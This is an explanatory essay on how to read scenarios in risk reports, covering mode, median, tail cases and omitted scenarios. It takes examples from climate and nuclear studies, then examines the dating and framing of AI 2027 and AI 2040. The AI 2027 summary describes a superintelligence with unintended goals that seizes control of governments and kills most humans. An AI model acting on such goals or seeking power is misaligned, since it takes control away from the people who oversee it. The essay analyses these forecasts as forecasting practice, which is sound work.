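# Median and Tail Scenarios in Risk Reports, and What Their Authors Endorse

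## Mode, median, tail and the reasons a scenario is left out

Risk reports describe what might go wrong in a field, such as public health, nuclear power or banking, so that people can prepare for it. Many use scenarios, which are descriptions of how the future could unfold. A scenario may show the future its authors think most likely, one from the middle of their range, or an unlikely one they think worth preparing for. Some show a future the authors would like to bring about. These can look much alike, since each may be a series of dates and events, perhaps with a chart. Readers have to work out whether the authors expect this future, fear it or want it, and they often guess wrong. For example, many took RCP8.5, a high-end climate scenario, for the expected one.

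A reader who finds a disaster missing from a report may also conclude that the authors thought it could not happen, when in fact they had no model for it or nobody had asked them about it. Sorting out these mistakes takes a few terms from probability and a little arithmetic.

### One distribution, three answers

Suppose a panel of experts wants to say when some event will happen, and settles on these invented figures:

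| Year of the event | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 15% | 35% |
| 3 | 12% | 47% |
| 4 | 10% | 57% |
| 5 | 8% | 65% |
| 6 to 14 (treated as year 10) | 20% | 85% |
| Later (treated as year 34) | 15% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely value, here year 1, with a 20% chance. Years 6 to 14 also total 20%, but that is spread over nine years. The median is the value with a 50% chance on either side, here year 4, because the running total of the probabilities passes 50% during that year. The mean is the average weighted by probability, calculated by multiplying each year by its chance and adding the results, which gives 8.76, or about year 9.

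A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50th percentile. In the table, the 85th percentile falls at the end of year 14.

So the panel could truthfully answer "year 1", "year 4" or "year 9", depending on whether the questioner meant the mode, the median or the mean. More than half of the mean comes from the last row. If the panel moved those late cases from year 34 to year 60, the mean would rise to almost 13, while the median and the mode would not change. The mode is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that the event does not happen in year 1.

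A tail scenario, good or bad, lies near one end of the distribution. In this example, the long tail is on the late side. Year 1 is at the early end of the range but is also the mode, so a scenario set earlier than the median isn't necessarily far-fetched. This matters for reading AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress set earlier than its authors' medians.

### Why detailed stories are improbable

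Strictly speaking, a median scenario is defined for only one quantity at a time. Suppose a country will get 80% of its electricity from one of three sources (coal, gas or wind) and 10% from each of the other two, with all three futures equally likely. The median share of each source is then 10%, so a scenario with every source at its median would supply only 30% of the country's electricity.

Real quantities seldom clash that badly, but the same difficulty arises whenever scenarios cover several quantities. The futures can't be arranged along a single line, so there is no midpoint with half of them on either side. "Median scenario" can only mean a scenario in which one named quantity takes its median value and the authors fill in the rest by judgement. The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, published in 2000, contains 40 scenarios of future greenhouse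 gas emissions. It says that none of them is a mean or median for all the driving forces and emissions, and warns users against building a central scenario out of the set. It also advises against taking population from one scenario and economic growth from another, because the combination might not be consistent.

Detail lowers probability as well. Take a story of ten steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. It may still be the best single story on offer. Suppose each step has just one alternative, and the 80% holds whatever came before. A rival story that departs at one particular step then has a chance of 2.7%, a quarter as much. The authors can say that no other sequence is as likely as theirs, and also that theirs will probably not happen. (The likeliest number of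 departures is two.)

People do not apply this arithmetic intuitively, and training in forecasting does not seem to change that. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The two together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension could also happen without an invasion. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two together. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself, but the difference between the groups is too large to attribute to chance.

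Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people estimate something different when a story includes a cause. People find it natural to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded, and that higher probability then raises their estimate that both will happen. The same habit leads people to give more weight to stories in which a plan succeeds step by step than to the many separate, individually unlikely ways it could fail.

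Multiplying probabilities has a much larger effect in the tail. If five factors are independent, the chance that all of them land in the worst 5% of their ranges is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10 million. An analyst who sets every factor to its worst-5% value and calls the result "the 5% case" overstates its probability by a factor of about 160,000. If the five factors add up, and each follows a bell curve of the same width, setting all of them at only about their 77th percentile brings the total to its 95th, which is the actual 5% case.

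That result depends heavily on the factors being independent, and nuclear engineers have reason to distrust that assumption. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which assessed accident risks at power plants, said that earlier methods had given failure estimates "so small as to contradict common experience". It therefore focused much of its effort on "common mode" failures, in which a single event knocks out several systems at once. If one storm can push all five factors into their worst 5% together, the true chance of that happening could be anything up to 5%.

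### Types of scenario

The word "scenario" can refer to several kinds of future. *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a guide from PBL, the Dutch environmental planning agency, includes both possible and desirable futures in its definition. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) classifies scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Five kinds of statement recur in risk reports.

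A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, all things considered, while a projection is a claim about what would follow if stated assumptions held. Climate scientists are fairly careful to distinguish the two. The *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, defines a climate prediction (a forecast, in the terms used here) as an estimate of the climate's actual evolution. *Climate projection*, from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, defines a climate projection as depending on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". A projection can therefore be sound even if what it describes never happens.

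Turning projections into a forecast requires a probability for each set of assumptions. For example, the chance of passing 3°C of warming is the chance on each emissions path multiplied by that path's probability, summed over all the paths. In *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) estimated how hard governments are likely to cut emissions, using today's carbon prices, limits on what societies would spend and, in one version, economists' published recommendations. Their median warming for 2100 was about 2.75°C, with a 35 to 40% chance of more than 3°C. They call such statements "bold", and the result depends heavily on the assumption that today's carbon prices show how governments will behave for decades.

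Many scenario authors decline to assign probabilities. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, give some good reasons. A handful of scenarios rarely covers everything that could happen, so their probabilities would usually not add up to 100%. The price of electricity will almost certainly not follow any scenario's path exactly. And when the reader is a government, its own decisions change the probabilities. Rebonato and colleagues answer that users still have to separate a tail event from a "clear and present danger", and that investors cannot value anything without probabilities of some sort. Both sides seem right about their own users. An engineer can check whether a sea wall would survive a given flood without knowing the flood's probability, but whoever decides how much to spend on the wall needs to know it.

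A baseline is the path against which authors compare other paths. It often assumes no new policy, so it need not be likely. The IPCC (2014) glossary describes baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" rather than predictions. A baseline that assumes no further action becomes less likely the more governments act on the report it appears in.

A stress scenario describes an extreme but conceivable event to test whether a plan, a bank or a building would cope. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory produced one for the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress was considering government compensation for the victims of a reactor accident and needed an upper limit on the damage. The laboratory paid little attention to probability, partly because no commercial plant was yet running. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study complained that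 people had "widely misunderstood" the results of such early work. The same commission had started that study, so the complaint was not disinterested, but the 1957 scenario was clearly meant to set an upper limit on the damage, not to estimate what to expect.

A recommended scenario shows how to reach a goal. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite a Greater London Authority climate plan with four scenarios, each a route to a carbon-neutral London by 2050. All four succeed because the planners wanted to compare routes, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that London will reach the goal.

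### Reasons to describe the centre, and reasons to explore the tail

The simplest reason to describe the centre is accuracy. A forecaster who must name one year and wants the smallest average miss should name the median. In the invented distribution, "year 4" misses by 6.8 years on average, "year 1" by 7.8 and "year 9" by 8.1. The mode is better for a forecaster who wants the best chance of being exactly right, and the mean suits one for whom large misses are especially harmful, because it minimises the average squared error.

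A forecaster who states a median can also be held to it. If events keep happening long after the medians, anyone can see that the forecasts were too early, but events can hardly ever refute someone who has only called a future plausible. A central path also gives ministries, banks and researchers a shared reference, so that their results differ for substantive reasons and not because each started from a different future. A shared reference need not be central, though. The IPCC writing team asked every climate-modelling group to run at least one scenario in common but refused to call any scenario the best guess.

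The argument for covering tail scenarios is that risk depends on both how often an event happens and how bad it is. A yearly accident that kills one person and a once-in-10,000-years accident that kills 10,000 both average one death a year. The rare accident probably won't happen in any given century, so a report that covered only the most likely future would leave it out.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figures from 1975 show the same pattern. The study team put the chance of a core melt, in which reactor fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The most likely melt would cause less than one death and under $1 million of damage outside the plant. But the team put the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million per reactor per year. By those figures, about one melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterwards, and a scenario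 based on the most likely melt would leave those deaths out. The team thought its probabilities might be off by a factor of five in either direction. An error of that size would change how serious the risk is, but the deaths would still be in the tail.

Planners also have reason to look at the tail because an ordinary year does not test an emergency plan. The danger is combining several unlucky conditions without accounting for how unlikely the combination is. Earlier reactor studies had tended to combine weather that disperses radioactivity poorly with a dense population nearby. According to the 1975 team, such conditions could multiply the consequences by 100 to 1,000 and reduce the probability by roughly the same factor.

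### Why a scenario may be missing

Authors leave scenarios out for at least six reasons, and only one of them, the judgement that a scenario is too improbable, amounts to ruling it out. The clearest example is a federal rule for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), which FindLaw still listed as current in January 2025, requires the Department of Energy to disregard any event with less than one chance in 100 million per year. That threshold is equivalent to about one chance in 10,000 over the first 10,000 years.

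Even here the threshold depends on the purpose. For some of the department's assessments, including the one on groundwater, the same rule also excludes events with less than one chance in 100,000 per year. An event just below that threshold has nearly a 10% chance of happening within 10,000 years. Readers therefore can't infer much about what anyone believes from the phrase "too improbable" unless they know the probability threshold, the period it covers and the purpose of the assessment.

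For the other five reasons the right phrase is that the authors set the scenario aside. The Reactor Safety Study supplies two of them. It covered only water-cooled reactors, the type then in use, so accidents at other designs fell outside the question. And the team could not fully cover sabotage, because it found no convincing way to estimate how likely an attack was. It called for continuing precautions all the same, which would be odd advice about something its authors had ruled out. (They did rule out a burst reactor vessel as a significant source of risk, after examining it.)

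Sometimes a report leaves out a scenario because the client did not ask for it. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 contain no new climate policy, such as fulfilment of the Kyoto Protocol's targets, because the panel's terms of reference required the team to exclude it. The omission therefore does not show that the team expected governments to do nothing.

Authors may also omit a future because it is undesirable. The London plan has no scenario in which the city misses its target, because its scenarios are meant as routes to meeting it. Other organisations can have a less innocent motive, such as avoiding embarrassment, and readers can seldom tell from the document alone.

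Finally, a scenario may be left out because nobody thought of it. The 1975 team admitted that it had "no way of proving" that it had considered every accident sequence that mattered, though it thought a serious oversight unlikely. Rebonato and colleagues point out that authors who start from a few narratives can accidentally rule out plausible futures. For example, one commercial set of climate scenarios has no future that combines low economic growth with low warming, or high growth with high warming.

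Readers are poor at noticing such omissions. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) gave people diagrams of the ways a system could fail, with some branches removed. Students and mechanics barely noticed what was missing. In a later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) found that people do not move all of the removed branches' probability to the branch marked "all other", and some of it is lost. Readers therefore tend to judge a scenario less likely when a report leaves it out, whatever the reason for the omission.

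Some omissions are hard to classify. The IPCC team decided against "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, and described the scenarios in the literature that it left out as "outlying", which could mean improbable or just unlike the rest. Wheatcroft and colleagues observe that anyone who drops a scenario for being unlikely has already judged its probability, even if the method is supposed not to require that. When authors give no reason for leaving out a scenario, it is fair to say only that they did not explain the omission.

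### Endorsing a scenario as likely, possible or desirable

To endorse a scenario is to put it forward as one's own view, but the word means little unless the writer adds "as likely", "as possible" or "as desirable". Anyone who endorses a scenario as likely must also think it possible, but a planner who calls a flood possible may think it has a 1% chance or a 60% chance, or may have no figure in mind. Desirability is separate from both, since people can recommend a future they do not expect, or expect one they dread.

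The IPCC team addressed all three senses in 2000. It assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, expressed no preference among them, and said they were not policy recommendations. It did call all its scenario groups "equally sound". One of them, A2, describes a divided world with high population growth and slow technological change, so it is fair to write that the team considered such a world possible. It would be false to write that the IPCC expects or proposes this world. It would also be false to write that the IPCC thinks it unlikely, because the team gave it no probability at all, rather than a low one.

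Authors can fail to distinguish these senses themselves. In 2014 a manager at National Grid, the British energy network company, explained that it attached no probabilities to its energy scenarios and liked to believe that each was "equally plausible". Wheatcroft and colleagues note that this arguably endorses the view that all the scenarios are equally likely. A reader given four such scenarios might understandably give each a 25% chance, although the company had said only that the true future lay somewhere among them.

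## AI 2027: a scenario set earlier than its authors' medians

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) is a story, told mostly month by month, about how artificial intelligence might overtake human abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project and wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more readable. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published it online on 3 April 2025 and has since published another scenario, *AI 2040*.

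In the story, AI agents get steadily better at programming during 2025 and 2026, and a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses them to speed up its own research. Early in 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. Over the rest of that year each generation of AI helps build the next, until OpenBrain has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Its goals differ from the ones the company tried to give it. Evidence of this leaks to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

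The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, the AIs gain effective control of governments and a fast-growing robot economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

In its foreword, AI 2027 calls the scenario its authors' "best guess", gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", and says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". A commenter on *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted a footnote in which the authors say they hope that what they depict does not come to pass. It would therefore be unfair to say that they endorse this future as desirable. Whether they endorsed it as likely is harder to answer, because the answer differs for the date, the broad plot and the details.

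### Why there are two endings

The authors wrote the race ending first and thought it was the more likely of the two. They then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland gave two main reasons for adding it. The authors wanted to work out what success would look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

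They also tried to write a slowdown that would still end well if a pause of two or three months was too short to make the AI safe, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. The published ending therefore depends on a short pause being enough, and Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier in it than it should. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was blunter. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 essay that gives his own views and not the institute's, he described the slowdown as an exercise in hope, full of "wildly optimistic miracles". The scenario's two endings should not be read as having a 50% chance each.

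### How the authors came to choose 2027

The year 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence) when drafting of the scenario began in January 2024, and had been since December 2022. Lifland, the other main forecaster, had a median of 2038 when drafting began. These medians come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post that defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

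Over the next 15 months their medians moved closer together. In February 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his back to 2028, mainly because Lifland and a colleague had convinced him with an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. By publication Lifland's had fallen to 2031, and the scenario was now set earlier than either man's median.

On launch day, Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that they had kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and "would be annoying to change". Lifland gave much the same account in the interview. A detailed story is hard to move by a year because each change affects everything after it. Kokotajlo later wrote that they had considered moving the date but decided that the delay would not alter the story's implications. He said they would have rewritten the story if they had stopped thinking 2027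 was plausible.

The team had also agreed that the story should represent Kokotajlo's view rather than an average, because Lifland thought giving one person the final say was better than design by committee. Lifland has since said it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's.

The authors have described 2027 in slightly different ways. A note they added to the foreword in November 2025 calls it "our modal (most likely) year". Lifland told AXRP that the team saw it as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one. Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with about a 20% chance that things would go at least that quickly. (Measured by date, that is the 20th percentile.)

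These descriptions are compatible, since the mode can come early in the range. Alexander's figure fits the view of Lifland, who put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 20 to 25% around the time of publication. It fits Kokotajlo's view less well, since his median of 2028 implies a chance somewhat under 50% by the end of 2027. When people later asked whether he had honestly believed in so short a timeline, he said yes.

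### Why a story built from likely steps runs smooth and early

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking each time what would plausibly come next. When they reached the end, they scrapped it and started again. Lifland used an example to illustrate a flaw in writing a best guess this way.

Suppose each month has a 3% chance of a startling event. A writer who always picks the most likely entry will write "nothing startling" every month. Yet the chance of 36 months passing without a startling event is only about 33% (0.97 to the 36th power). Like the ten-step story earlier, the uneventful story is the most likely single story but will probably not come true. The 36 stories with exactly one startling event have a combined chance of 37%, slightly more than the uneventful one.

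A writer therefore has to choose between a story that is too calm and one with a particular shock that probably won't happen. Lifland said that the authors tried not to make theirs too normal and probably didn't go far enough, but he also recognized that critics would single out any bizarre event. Harms called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and said that a couple of strange events would make it more realistic overall, even though those particular events would be unlikely.

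A scenario without surprises tends to give an early date, because surprises are usually more likely to slow things down than to speed them up. One defender of the scenario compared it to a project plan that takes four months when written out step by step, when the best estimate, which includes delays, is six. The defender thought the four-month version was more useful to a colleague who wants to follow or criticise the reasoning, and the six-month version was better for planning.

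An invented example shows where the extra two months can come from. Suppose the project has four independent stages, each with a 75% chance of taking one month and a 25% chance of taking three. The most likely length of each stage is one month, so a plan that adds up the most likely lengths comes to four months. But all four stages go to plan only 32% of the time, while exactly one overruns 42% of the time. The most likely total is therefore six months, which is also the median and the mean.

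Harms thought that AI 2027 had this problem, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Harms argued that a hardware breakthrough could speed up AI, but by less than strict regulation or a war over Taiwan could slow it down. Harms also predicted that the story would look too fast in hindsight, because some unlikely event it had left out would have happened.

This explains well why the story is so smooth, but not really why it is set in that year. Kokotajlo says he set the date from his median for AGI, which already allowed for delays, and that his view later changed but the draft did not. The method could have produced an early date on its own, but here the authors had chosen the date beforehand.

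"The likeliest next step" also depends on how the writer divides up the possibilities. Lifland has given the example of an AI's goals. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI has the goals its makers intended, and a 10% chance of each of seven different wrong goals (again, invented figures). The intended goals are the most likely single outcome, although the AI is more than twice as likely to end up with wrong ones. The authors therefore decided first whether the AI would have wrong goals, which they thought it would, and then chose one of the more likely wrong goals. They treated scientific breakthroughs similarly. No particular breakthrough was likely in any given month, but they expected some before AI could automate programming, so they picked candidates and included them in the scenario.

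That procedure is sensible, but it means the story as a whole isn't a mode in any strict sense. Lifland has said that "mode" applies only to the date and has no clear definition for most other choices.

### Details the authors doubted

Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether the AI would have the wrong goals and how involved the government would get. They filled in many of the details knowing that each was improbable.

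The AI's goals are the clearest case. In the story, the AI comes to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power. Lifland recalled giving that outcome "maybe 10% or 20%". The authors had listed many possible goals and none seemed clearly the most likely, so whichever they chose would probably have been wrong.

AI 2027 puts a single company, OpenBrain, well ahead of its rivals. That had seemed a reasonable default in early 2024, when OpenAI appeared to be in front. By publication the authors thought a close race was increasingly likely, but they kept OpenBrain's lead because changing it would have meant reworking the whole story. Harms objected at the time and called the idea of one front-runner "very wrong". Lifland now thinks they could have seen the closer race coming. The assumption matters to the plot because a lone leader can hide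 its best systems from the public for months, which would be harder for rivals at the same level.

The race ending also presents human extinction with more certainty than the authors had. When they wrote the story, many of them thought there was roughly a 50% chance that an AI that had taken control would kill all humans, and Lifland now puts it below 50%. He reasons that such an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive. He was more confident that humans in that ending would have lost control by the end of 2027 than about what would happen to them afterwards, and he said the authors had no strong view on the 2030 date for extinction.

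The speed of the takeoff was closer to the centre of the authors' range. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. In a passage on why their uncertainty grows after 2026, which Manuel included when reposting the first half on the Effective Altruism Forum, the authors called that pace "roughly our median guess", but thought it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. The takeoff's speed is therefore about a median, its starting date is about a mode, and the AI's goals are a guess that will probably turn out to be wrong, so it would be misleading to call the whole scenario either "median" or "modal".

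### The model published with the story

Alongside the story, the authors published a statistical model of when AI would be able to automate programming. The 2027 date came before the model, and Lifland said that the timelines work served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. Its main direct effect was to help push Kokotajlo's median back to 2028.

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, developed a measure of the length of task that an AI can complete with a given success rate, timed by how long skilled people need for it. Part of the model starts from this measure, at 15 minutes for an 80% success rate, with a first doubling after 4.5 months. It gives a little under half the weight to steady doubling, and the same weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the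 one before.

titotal showed that this second curve has an odd property. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 4.5 divided by 0.1, or 45 months. On this curve AI can do tasks of unlimited length in less than four years, however weak it is at the start. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a "superhuman coder", an AI far faster and cheaper than the best human programmers, was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. titotal also complained that the authors had fixed the 10% without giving any range of uncertainty, although the results depended heavily on it.

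Lifland defended the shape of the curve by arguing that if AI will one day beat the best humans at tasks of every length, METR's measure has to become infinite at some point. But he conceded that the 10% was a crude choice. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem for now, because forecasters don't agree on which trend to extend or how far it has to go.

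He accepted some of titotal's other objections and changed the model. He also found that it had exaggerated how much AI would speed up AI research, because it left out diminishing returns. In July 2025 he moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of such corrections. He did not accept titotal's view that this kind of exercise has little value.

titotal had a complaint about presentation too: a gripping story and sophisticated-looking charts had together persuaded people to treat 2027 as the result of rigorous forecasting, when it was not the median of any of the authors. That seems largely fair. The charts gave the date more support than the model could justify. But since the date rested on Kokotajlo's own judgement, a bad model is a reason to trust it less, not evidence that he didn't believe it.

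### The medians after publication

For most of the year after publication, both forecasters moved later. In 2026 they moved back.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (drafting begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
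| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The medians in the April 2026 row are those in the row above minus about a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that both had moved earlier by that amount, mainly because AI was getting better at programming faster than the forecasters had expected.

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the measures it could quantify was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised that to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and reported that their forecasts had shortened slightly again.

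A much larger change followed on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to a METR estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

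AI 2027's authors all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their test for AGI is AI that can automate all white-collar work, and they put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so 2027 may again be the median for some of them.

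These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The forecasters settled on that assumption only in August 2026. Before then, some of them had made it, while others had predicted what they thought would actually happen. Strictly speaking, their recent medians are closer to projections than forecasts, which matters because the same people are calling for a pause. A newspaper could fairly report that they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial slowdown. If it left out that condition, it would wrongly suggest that they expect their own proposal to fail.

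### Comparing an old mode with a new median

AI 2027 reached far more people than its authors had expected. Lifland put its reception at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible, and said the title was one reason so many readers focused on 2027.

In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates, several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their date for the end of humanity. The group replied with a list of errors, naming the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*, though it did not attribute every error to every outlet. Some had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Some had attributed the default figures on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's settings. The central mistake was to compare the old mode with a new median, or with the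 new model's result under median settings, and report the difference as a change of mind.

Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, repeated the error in October, nine months after the correction. According to the article, Kokotajlo had revised his median in January from 2027 to 2034. His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of between two and three years since publication. None of his recorded medians is near 2034, though Lifland's median at the time was close to it. The article was also out of date by October, because both men had been moving their medians earlier since the spring.

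A less obvious mistake is to read a result "with median settings" as the median result. The new model has many inputs, each with a range. The forecasters can run it thousands of times with different values and take the median of the results, or set every input to its median and run it once. The two methods can give quite different dates. In the four-stage project, the median length of each stage is one month, so a single run with median settings gives four months, while the median of many runs would be six.

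The authors took some of the blame for comparisons of their old mode with their new median. They called the comparison wrong but "tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's, because journalists kept assuming the figures were his.

### Whether the mode was a fair choice

Some readers objected to the choice of year itself, as well as to how the authors had explained it. One critic asked why the authors, whose medians were 2028 and 2031, had not set the story in 2029 or 2030, and said that picking the most likely year felt "a bit" disingenuous. Lifland replied that a year seemed fine to him as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it.

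The year passes the first half of that test, since it was at about the 20th to 25th percentile for Lifland and not far below the 50th for Kokotajlo. But that half is very lenient. For the invented panel in the earlier table of probabilities, it would allow a story set anywhere from year 1 to year 14. Two groups with identical beliefs could set their scenarios more than a decade apart and both pass, so readers can learn very little from the date alone and must rely almost entirely on the second half of the test, openness.

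AI 2027 disclosed its authors' medians in the first footnote, Kokotajlo raised them in interviews, and Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the title, headings and charts all pointed to 2027, and many more people saw those than read the footnote. Harms wrote within weeks of publication that the caveat should have been more visible. Kokotajlo has said he did not expect people to make so much of the difference between the mode and the median.

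The critic also worried that if 2027 passes without a superintelligence, people may dismiss the authors and ignore later warnings, and thought a date towards the end of the decade would have been more prudent. Another reader answered that it is also prudent to warn people about a danger that could arrive sooner than they think, even if the chance is below 50%. Both arguments are about the effect on the audience, so neither shows what the authors believed. After the November update, a story set in 2030 might well have looked late to them, though nobody could have known that in April 2025.

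Setting AI 2027 in the modal year is therefore less objectionable than how the scenario was labelled. A story has to happen in some year, and the most likely year is a defensible choice, but readers needed the medians next to the title to see that the authors thought AGI would probably come later. The authors added a note to the foreword in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, but in the note's main text they wrote only that their medians were "somewhat longer".

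## Two AI scenarios labelled "not a prediction"

In 2026 two groups published detailed stories about AI and told readers not to take them as predictions. The AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a future the group recommends but thinks unlikely. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, described an economic collapse that it wanted investors to be ready for. Readers can infer from the label "not a prediction" only that the authors don't endorse the story as likely.

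### What Plan A recommends

AI 2040 came out on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland are among its six authors, but Thomas Larsen, who had earlier founded an AI safety advocacy group, started the project and had the final say.

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US election, and in 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown to China, which agrees. The two countries count their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and stop training new models until they have better checks. Most of the world joins the deal, and research restarts in 2030, more slowly and in public view. In 2035, once AI equals top human experts in every field, the governments pause again to work out how to make it trustworthy. By then AIs and robots do most of the work, and Americans receive a large state dividend. In 2040 people hand much of their control over the world to AIs, and the work towards superintelligence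 resumes. The governments also arrange to destroy the newer data centres if the deal collapses, so that neither country can use them to race ahead.

Without the deal, AI would take over all AI research in 2030. That year was Larsen's median when the project began, as 2027 was Kokotajlo's when AI 2027 began. Kokotajlo expects it to happen sooner than 2030, and in July 2026 he gave a 50% chance that it happens by the end of 2028.

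AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the post announcing the scenario, calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction" but "plausible enough to aim for". The authors therefore endorse it as desirable and possible, but not as likely. They also qualify how desirable it is. The post's subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of", and they write that Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI, might be better. They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a complete halt to break down eventually.

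### How likely the authors think it is

Published accounts of the authors' own odds differ. The summary of a Kokotajlo interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives 5 to 20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) gives 3 to 15%, citing Lifland's comparison of the plans in a supplement on the scenario's website.

The range to quote for Plan A is 3 to 15%, because Hamamoto traces it to the scenario's own supplement, which defines the plan as a verified international slowdown with full openness about research. A somewhat higher figure for "something like it" is consistent with this range, because that phrase also covers futures such as a slowdown with less openness.

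| Plan | What happens | Authors' chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown agreed with China | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends its lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
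| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The authors' chances are ranges across the five who gave estimates. The last two columns are Lifland's own medians, which assume that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The supplement counts Plan S under "other".

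All five consider Plan D the most likely path. Larsen gives it a 50% chance, but the other four give it between 25% and 30%, so they think the world probably won't follow it.

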